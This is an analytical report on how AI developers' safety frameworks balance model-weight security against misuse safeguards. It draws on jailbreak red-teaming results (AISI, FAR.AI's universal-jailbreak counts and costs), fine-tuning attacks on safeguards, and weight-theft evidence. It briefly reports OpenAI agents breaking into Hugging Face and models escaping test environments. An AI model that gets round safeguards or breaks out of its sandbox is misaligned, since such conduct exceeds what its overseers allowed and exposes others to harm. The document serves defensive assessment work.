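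SL2+, which is new in version 3.1, builds on RAND's SL2. It adds measures against insiders, whom SL2 does not cover, and against well-resourced non-state attackers. The measures may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and exercises that simulate advanced attackers.

The same version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons. A model that reaches it needs deployment mitigations and an assessment of the remaining risk, but no safety case. Google recommends no particular security level for such a model, so it only needs security that Google judges "adequate".

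For misuse, Google requires deployment mitigations only before external release, while it requires security for further development as well. However, the framework requires a full capability assessment only before the first external release. Google tries to catch dangerous models earlier by testing checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and by setting "alert thresholds" below each critical level. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, a model could have it for some time before anyone applies the necessary security.

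Google does not spell out what happens if a protection falls short. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model was acceptable if "for example" it met the conditions on safeguards and security, and version 3.1 dropped "for example". This implies that Google would stop developing or not release a model that fails them, but Google does not promise to delete weights, as Anthropic once did. Google can also accept lower security in some cases, for instance when other developers' similar models are no better protected. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities.

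### Work through the row on weapons

Suppose Google finds that a new model could help a small group with a known biological weapon, and that the expected harm is severe. To judge the security level, an assessor has to understand Google's reason for it. Google accepts that theft or a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging", but says the people the model would help most are unlikely to threaten its weights at the level of RAND's OC3, the class of syndicates and insiders that SL3 is meant to stop.

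This security requirement reflects the "different attackers" objection, because Google matches the level of security to the small group's own ability to steal the weights. But the group doesn't need that ability if a syndicate steals the weights and publishes them. The additional measures in SL2+ partly address this, since they target well-resourced groups and insiders. Google doesn't claim that they would stop such thieves as reliably as SL3 should, and it doesn't estimate how likely stolen weights are to spread.

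For the deployment half of the row, the governance body has to decide separately whether safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "from the proposed external deployment" to an acceptable level. It can consider how often the model refuses, how well it resists jailbreaks, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A footnote defines misuse risk as covering "deployed or exfiltrated models", so Google's definition would allow a single calculation for both routes. But under the decision rule, safeguards are judged by the risk from release, and security is judged mainly by a fixed level.

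Both halves of Google's framework largely leave out employees who misuse a model internally. The deployment process for misuse covers only external releases. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to deal with insider misuse at these levels.

### OpenAI separates development from release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, OpenAI compares the help a High model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the whole engineering process without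 human intervention.

| Capability | Required during development | Required before external release |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | Security controls at the High standard | Misuse safeguards at the High standard |
| High in cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Misuse safeguards at the High standard |
| High in AI self-improvement | Security controls | No misuse safeguards specified |
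| Critical in any of these | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical standards, then safeguards and security that meet them | The same |

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly lists only security controls for High self-improvement. Like Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's framework therefore includes no safeguards against customers who might use such a model to speed up their own AI research.

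OpenAI had already separated the two defences in the beta version of its framework. It allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, but based the level of security on the risk before safeguards. The reasoning is sound, since most safeguards would stop working if the weights were stolen.

To meet the 2025 standard for misuse, OpenAI has to show that at least one of three claims covers every plausible way of causing severe harm. It can claim that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring would stop them before they did too much harm, or that the people with access would not misuse it. Suggested evidence includes how often skilled testers succeed with given resources, how long OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can create undetected. An assessor would need much of this information to estimate J, the cost of a sustained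 jailbreak.

The security standard is much less helpful for estimating T, the cost of theft. It lists sensible practices, such as multi-factor authentication, network segmentation, checks on suppliers, continuous monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI says its security practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", but it does not specify how capable those adversaries might be, so an assessor can't tell whether the standard should stop a criminal syndicate or only an opportunist.

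OpenAI brings the defences together in a Safeguards Report. Its staff have to identify the routes to severe harm in a given deployment, match each route to "security controls and safeguards", and assess the remaining risk. This is more promising than Anthropic's separate reports under version 2.2, because one document could show that a route is still open. But the framework doesn't specify how to combine the routes or how much risk is too much.

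If the protections are inadequate, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it determined that a model called Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI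 model at that level.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified standards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also imposed its strictest security requirements on work involving Astra. Some of Astra's training and evaluations met these requirements by 18 August, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on whether those requirements count as the missing Critical standards, which an outsider can't easily judge.

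The new approach also covers more of OpenAI's internal work. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and internal use with tools. After 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient.

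The review before internal deployment goes beyond the 2025 framework, which required High misuse safeguards only for external release. But these changes respond mainly to models that break out of a test environment. Some of the measures probably hinder thieves too, because a cluster with less internet access offers fewer ways to copy weights out. OpenAI would still have to say which thieves it means to stop, and how the risk of theft affects the safeguards a released model needs.

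### The EU code names a security goal

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They can show compliance by signing the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which requires them to give the AI Office a framework for managing these risks. The code has separate commitments for safety mitigations and security.

Under the safety commitment, a developer's mitigations have to be robust to attacks such as jailbreaking and further training. They also have to suit the way the developer releases the model. A company that plans to publish its weights, for example, can't rely on a classifier that runs on its own servers. The code therefore accounts for the loss of these safeguards when a developer deliberately releases the weights.

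The security commitment deals with model weights being taken without permission. A developer must set a Security Goal that states which attackers its security is meant to stop. OpenAI's 2025 standard lacks this information. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities. The code doesn't fix a RAND level, so two developers with similar models could set quite different goals.

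A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can also stop protecting a model's weights once it has published them. The safety commitment has no similar exemption for less capable models, so a developer might have to protect an older hosted model against jailbreaks but not against theft. That is reasonable if the downloadable model gives attackers everything the older one would, but less so if the older model is weaker overall yet better at the one task that makes it dangerous. An assessor should therefore compare the two models on that task.

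OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the code and also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. It sets a far lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It counts risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of OpenAI's models, which is broad enough to include theft, since thieves take weights from storage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further mitigations. Together, these rules would allow OpenAI to add up the risks from deployment and theft, but the document describes misuse safeguards and security in separate sections and contains no formula for adding the risks.

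### How twelve frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

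The separate scores for each defence are more useful for judging whether the two fit each other than the overall scores, in which a good score on one can hide a bad score on the other. Stelling and colleagues call weight security "containment" and misuse safeguards "deployment". For each, they scored how clearly a company defines the level of protection it must reach and, separately, how well it describes the measures for reaching it.

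| Company | Defines the security it needs | Defines the misuse safeguards it needs | Describes security measures | Describes misuse measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10–30% |
| Anthropic | Not listed | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Not listed | Not listed | 40% |
| xAI | Not listed | Not listed | 0% | 10–30% |

(The columns on defining protection show scores for descriptions in words. "Not listed" means that no figure appears here, and should not be read as zero.)

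OpenAI and Meta each score 75% in one of the first two columns and 10% in the other, in opposite order. Both average 42.5%, but the 10% means each company has said almost nothing precise about how good one of its defences has to be. If overall protection depends on the weakest defence, that 10% matters more than the average.

Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and the steps by which a model might help cause them. For a Critical model, Meta limits access to a small number of experts. It promises to reduce misuse risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define "moderate". Meta commits to stopping development if its protections fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. A model that gave the same dangerous help as a competitor's might not meet that condition.

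xAI's framework defines the harm it wants to avoid more precisely than most, as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. On security, Stelling and colleagues found little beyond a statement that xAI has "appropriate information security standards". xAI lists misuse measures but doesn't specify which apply at which capability level. It says it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". An earlier draft had specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version.

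No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Amazon scored highest for showing that its security measures were sufficient, at 50%, and no company scored above 25% for showing that its misuse measures were sufficient.

These figures measure what companies have written down. A company might have excellent security that it doesn't describe, or ignore a promise that scored well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that scoring takes judgement. SaferAI, where all of them worked during the research, helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which got the highest score (90%) for defining the security it needs. The results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are out of date, since the paper covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and quotes Google's wording from before version 3.1.

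### No framework makes one defence depend on the other

Nearly all of these documents cover the danger that a model could help people with limited skills or resources use a known biological weapon, so it is the easiest one to compare.

| Framework | Weight security | Misuse safeguards | When they are due, and what follows a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Precautions against opportunistic theft recommended; Anthropic plans to keep at least ASL-3 | A strong argument that covers both product use and theft | Anthropic expects to meet this continuously; no automatic pause |
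| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | SL2+, or whatever Google otherwise judges adequate | Remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case | Security for further development, safeguards before release; no release without approval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High standard, with no class of attacker named | High standard, based on robustness, monitoring or trusted access | Security during development, safeguards before release; leadership decides what to do |
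| Meta | Access limited according to capability | Risk reduced to "moderate levels" | Development stops if protections fail and the model "uniquely enables" the threat |
| xAI | "Appropriate" standards | A list of measures not tied to capability levels | xAI "may" temporarily shut the system down |
| EU code | A Security Goal that names attackers, unless the model is exempt | Robust against attack and suited to the form of release | Throughout the model's life; the developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

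Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks base the required strength of each defence on the model's abilities, regardless of the state of the other defence. Google recommends SL2+ for this model whether its classifiers are excellent or poor. OpenAI's High standards for one defence do not become stricter if testers find a weakness in the other. Stelling and colleagues report no rule linking the two defences at Meta or xAI either.

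Anthropic's argument about both routes comes closest to one. Suppose a developer must keep a group of attackers' chance of getting access to 5% or less, and that the two routes are independent. If the chance of a jailbreak rises from 1% to 4%, the highest acceptable chance of theft falls from about 4% to about 1%. Under such a limit, weaker classifiers would require stronger security, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

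This works only while each route is below the limit by itself. If the chance of a jailbreak is 6%, even perfect weight security would not bring the total down to 5%. OpenAI's November post describes a different kind of compensation, in which the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain that the model is aligned. That can work because a sandbox may contain a model that misbehaves. Weight security can't make up for poor classifiers this way, because it doesn't stop a customer with a jailbreak.

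## Compare the present strength of the two barriers

A limit on the combined chance of jailbreak and theft is useful only if an assessor can estimate the chance of each. Public evidence is much better for jailbreaks than for theft. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a hosted model, and several groups have published what it took. Outsiders can't lawfully try to steal a developer's weights without permission, so most of what they know about weight security comes from the developer or from leaks.

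### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The best figures on expert effort come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. According to UKTN (2025), the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

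In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so better models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. An assessor therefore can't use a developer's result for biological weapons to judge its safeguards against anything else.

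AISI's more recent results concern hacking. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card by Penligent, a security vendor.

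These testers had advantages an ordinary attacker lacks. For GPT-5.6, they had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they could see more of the system than a customer can. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given US and British government researchers access to their models, classifiers and training data. A criminal without this access would presumably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

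Anthropic's evidence about its own classifiers is mostly about biological weapons, the only subject the classifiers covered when Claude Opus 4 came out. Its researchers had tested an earlier version of the method over thousands of hours. Anthropic concluded that finding a universal jailbreak takes significant effort from experts, and that some jailbreaks make the model's answers much worse. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to attack the classifiers on an older model. This programme and other tests produced "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", for which Anthropic says it found fixes. It aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks of each discovery. Outsiders were still finding jailbreaks in the biological classifiers between April and September 2026, and Anthropic used those jailbreaks to grade its automated system.

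### A comparison of four developers

Only one of these tests compares developers under the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports this test, which FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, ran in July 2026. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

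| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

With expert guidance, 77% of attempts on Grok 4.5 produced a universal jailbreak, compared with about 6% of random attempts. Grok 4.5 did better than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, in only one of five areas, biological threats, where the number of universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance fell from ten to none. In the cyber area, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost only $24.

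FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the $14,000 figure applies to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit, and that a model with no universal jailbreak in the test "is not certified secure". Even within the test, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, whose safeguards experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken in six hours. Both results can be right, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI broke them, and FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. One of the methods it excluded was an automated technique, announced by AISI in February 2026, for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's test is therefore better evidence of what an attacker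 can do by recombining common methods, while AISI's is better evidence of what specialists can do with the developer's help. A lone extremist is more like the first kind of attacker, and a criminal syndicate is probably somewhere in between.

All these results will quickly become outdated. GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded the OpenAI models that were tested, and no AISI post up to late October 2026 has a title indicating a newer figure for jailbreak effort.

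### From hours of effort to expected harm

Whether six hours is short enough to matter depends on how long the attacker's project takes and how soon the developer closes the jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn measured effort into an estimate of harm. The paper's hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, and is worried about novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. These novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

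The developer proceeds in four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A paid red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered as the hours pass. The testers need at least a novice's skill and resources, and a large reward for succeeding.
3. A separate team measures how hard it is to get round account bans, and the developer adds this time to the red team's hours.
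4. The developer combines the total with experts' estimates of how many novices try each year, how long they persist and how likely they are to succeed.

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages that chance over all novices.

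Safeguards slow the novice down, which lowers p(t), the novice's chance of success after time t. If evading the safeguards adds two months to the novice's work, the chance of success after four months with safeguards equals the chance after two months without them. The developer calculates R for the guarded model, then subtracts the harm that novices would have caused with no model.

As an invented example, suppose ten novices try each year. Five give up after two months and five after six. With an unguarded model, the chance of success is 0.2% after one month's work, 1% after two, 2% after three and 5% after six. Safeguards double the time the work takes.

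| | No model | Unguarded model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for those who stop at two months | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success for those who stop at six months | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The guarded model adds 0.08 successes a year, compared with 0.27 for the unguarded one. Doubling the time the novices take removes about 70% of the added risk, even though any of them could eventually get every answer.

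The method also helps a developer decide how fast it must respond when its safeguards fail. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues assumed that a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices needed time to make use of the jailbreak. The hypothetical developer promises to fix such a problem or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough in this case but too slow for a harm that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

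Theft barely appears in this safety case. The risk estimate holds only if the safeguards stay in place. The evidence that they will is the developer's own commitments about testing and responding to new risks, and a judgement that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. But a thief doesn't need to remove the hosted model's safeguards, because a stolen copy runs without most of them. If novices got a stolen copy, p(t) would return to its values without safeguards, and the developer couldn't restrict their access.

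An assessor can add theft to the estimate. Let s be the chance that novices have the use of an unguarded copy. The added risk in the example is then

(1 − s) × 0.08 + s × 0.27

If s is 5%, the total rises only from 0.08 to about 0.09. If better safeguards then cut the risk through the product from 0.08 to 0.01 and s stays at 5%, the total is about 0.023. More than half of that comes from theft, so a developer that left theft out would be reporting less than half of the risk its model adds. As a developer's safeguards improve, its safety case depends more on a claim about security that the red team can't test.

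### What outsiders know about weight security

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. The newspaper also cited warnings in security assessments about a significant risk from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers.

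The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because a company at SL3 should be able to stop a crime syndicate, while one just below it is assured of protection only against opportunistic attacks. The report therefore gives good reason to doubt that either company could stop a determined state, but it doesn't show whether they could stop a syndicate that might sell or publish the weights.

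Other estimates are close to the newspaper's. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at about SL3. Ladish (2024), who had previously worked on Anthropic's security team, made an "informed guess" in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. If he and the Financial Times's sources are right, the two companies have moved up by less than one level in nearly three years. These estimates may not be independent, however, since people who write about AI security read each other's work.

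Developers' own statements mostly list what they have installed. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. It described its limits on outgoing data as "preliminary" and expected them to become strict enough over time to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights undetected. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of its controls and made important suggestions, but Anthropic did not publish the audits. According to *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk*, OpenAI says its measures include access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. An assessor could not determine from either list whether a syndicate could steal the weights.

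RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, makes such claims easier to check. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue of security measures, to address 31 attack vectors (ways of reaching the weights) that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them gradually within six to twelve months. A developer that began when the report came out would finish between February and August 2027, so it would be unsurprising if it fell just short of SL3 in December 2026.

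An assessor can use this list to ask which of the 31 vectors remain open and who has checked. The number of controls alone is a poor guide. Anthropic's "more than 100" new controls in 2025 do not put it 100/262 of the way to SL3, because they added to existing measures and Anthropic counted them differently. A completed list is also weaker evidence than a test in which skilled people try and fail to steal the weights.

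Occasional break-ins give outsiders a little more evidence about security. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Three people with an AI model are much closer to the attackers SL2 should stop than to a state. But breaking into a company is only part of stealing its weights, which normally have further protection.

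The absence of a publicly known theft by a state is weak evidence of good security. Ladish points out that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists had never appeared in public disclosures, and he concludes that victims never detect most attacks by states.

### Why the two kinds of evidence do not convert

AISI's hours measure how long a particular team needed to break a particular version of a model, while a security level describes the kind of attacker a system should stop. To compare the hours with SL3, an assessor has to judge which attackers could do what AISI's team did in six hours. A lone extremist might not manage it in six months, but a state could hire people as good as AISI's.

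The strength of the evidence also differs. FAR.AI published its counts, definitions and method, so another group could repeat the test. The claim about SL3 comes from two unnamed people describing assessments that outsiders can't examine. Some of this secrecy has a reasonable motive, since a detailed account of a developer's weaknesses would help thieves. But it makes "SL3" much more uncertain than "six hours", though both sound equally precise.

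A theft also gives attackers access for longer than a jailbreak does. If attackers find six universal jailbreaks a year and the developer closes each after ten days, attackers have access for 60 days, or about 16% of the year. A novice who needs three months of help would repeatedly lose access. If the chance of theft is 2% per year, the chance of at least one theft within three years is nearly 6%. The thief can then use the copy indefinitely, so a theft can give an attacker more than a jailbreak even if the theft takes a year to plan and the jailbreak takes six hours to find.

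### Name the least capable attacker likely to succeed

An assessor can compare the two barriers by identifying, for a stated harm, the least capable attacker likely to succeed by jailbreaking the model and the least capable likely to succeed by stealing its weights. This comparison uses the classes of attacker in RAND's scale, which the security evidence already fits. For the safeguards, the assessor has to decide which classes have the skill and patience that the tests required, and whether they could keep the jailbreak working long enough to do the harm. For theft, the attacker must be able to run the stolen model as well as take it.

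The assessor also has to define "likely". Better than an even chance within a year is a reasonable threshold for most crimes, but it is too lenient for biological weapons, where many small groups might each have a small chance. If 1,000 groups each had a 1% chance of getting sustained access, about ten would be expected to succeed, even though no single group was likely to. For that harm, the assessor should repeat the assessment with a much lower threshold, perhaps one in 1,000.

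OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good model for this comparison because both AISI and FAR.AI tested its safeguards and the Financial Times covered OpenAI's security. The harm considered here is a serious cyberattack that needs weeks of the model's help, and "likely" means a probability above 50%. The entries below are judgements from the evidence above, and no one has measured them directly.

| Attacker | Sustained access by jailbreak | Access by stealing and running the weights |
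|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Unlikely, unless someone publishes a jailbreak that keeps working | Very unlikely |
| Professional hacker or small skilled team | Probably | Unlikely if OpenAI is close to SL3 |
| Crime syndicate or insider with good access | Very probably | Uncertain, and likelier than not if OpenAI is below SL3 |
| State-sponsored group | Almost certainly | Probably |

The least capable attacker who could succeed by jailbreaking is probably a small skilled team. FAR.AI's attempts all failed, which suggests that an amateur using common methods would fail too, but AISI's experts succeeded within hours. A team without AISI's access would need longer, and would also have to avoid OpenAI's monitoring for weeks after finding the jailbreak. The least capable attacker could instead be a syndicate if that monitoring is very good, or an amateur if a working jailbreak circulates on a forum.

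The best guess for the weakest attacker who could steal the weights is a syndicate or a well-placed insider, because such attackers should start to fail "at or just below SL3". If OpenAI is comfortably at SL3, a state-sponsored group is plausible. The Hacktron break-in is a weak reason to consider a small skilled team, since there is no evidence that it put the weights within reach.

On these estimates, bypassing the product's safeguards takes an attacker about one class less capable than stealing the weights does. But the ranges overlap, so an assessor should not be very confident even about which barrier is weaker. The uncertainty would shrink most if independent testers tried to jailbreak the released version with only a customer's access, and if someone outside OpenAI confirmed which of RAND's 31 attack vectors the company had closed.

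Sometimes an assessor needs evidence about only one barrier. If an amateur with $24 can find a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5, then the least capable attacker who could jailbreak it for hacking is already near the bottom of the scale. Better security would therefore keep few people from using the model for hacking, whatever xAI's security level is. For biological weapons, though, expert guidance produced no universal jailbreak, so the difficulty of stealing the weights could matter a great deal. The Financial Times's report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, not xAI.

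## Adjust for what survives theft and what is freely available

The calculations so far assume that a stolen copy gives the thief all of the model's capabilities, and that an attacker who can neither jailbreak the model nor steal it gets no help. But a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that a thief gets less. An attacker can also download a somewhat weaker model that someone has published, and neither of the developer's defences can prevent that.

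### Knowledge the model never had

Refusal training leaves most of what a model knows about a dangerous subject in its weights, so further training can undo the refusals cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to compromise the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. With filtering, the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the data before training, so the model never learns it. A thief who wants that knowledge has to teach it to the stolen copy.

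In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for biology. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Their filter searched every document for keywords drawn from about 24,000 documents on weapons-related biology. One version discarded every document with at least two keywords, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Another used a small classifier to recheck some of these documents. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

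O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtering with questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were too easy to game (always picking the longest answer scored 46%), so they dropped those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance in one format. Their performance in other subjects did not appear to suffer.

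The researchers then simulated an attacker who had the weights and wanted to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

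They think the attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering hinders a lone extremist far more than a state, which may have its own weapons specialists.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a thief could connect a stolen copy to a search engine or a library of papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could also use it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But experts search better than novices, and models trained on a subject may likewise search better than models that weren't. According to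 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), nobody seems to have tested whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool can match a model trained on that knowledge on complex tasks.

Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, stopped the filtered models from using the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied information.

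A developer that hosts its model can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the filtered knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database, although the developer would have to guard the database too.

### Resistance added after training

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer whose model already has the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards that are harder to remove from a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al.) describes a method called TAR, which first suppresses the knowledge and then trains the model to withstand attempts to restore it. The paper reports that the safeguard survived hundreds of steps of further training, and thousands in some tests.

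*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined TAR and a similar method, using the models that each method's developers had released. The defences failed after small changes to the tests. One failed when the researchers kept the original code and settings but put the training examples in a random order. The paper compares a trustworthy claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. An assessor learns very little from a developer's claim that its weights are "tamper-resistant" unless the developer also states which attacks were tried, with how much effort and by whom.

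Later evidence has mostly supported these doubts. Casper and colleagues report that developers of such methods often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but that the best method in outside tests resisted only several hundred training steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks work against more recent defences.

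Results are more encouraging for methods used during the original training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is promising for frontier models, though these are far larger than any they tested.

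Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using some of the discarded documents to push the model away from medical knowledge at regular intervals during training. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The results for their largest models, with about 1 billion weights, were:

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
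|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 times |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

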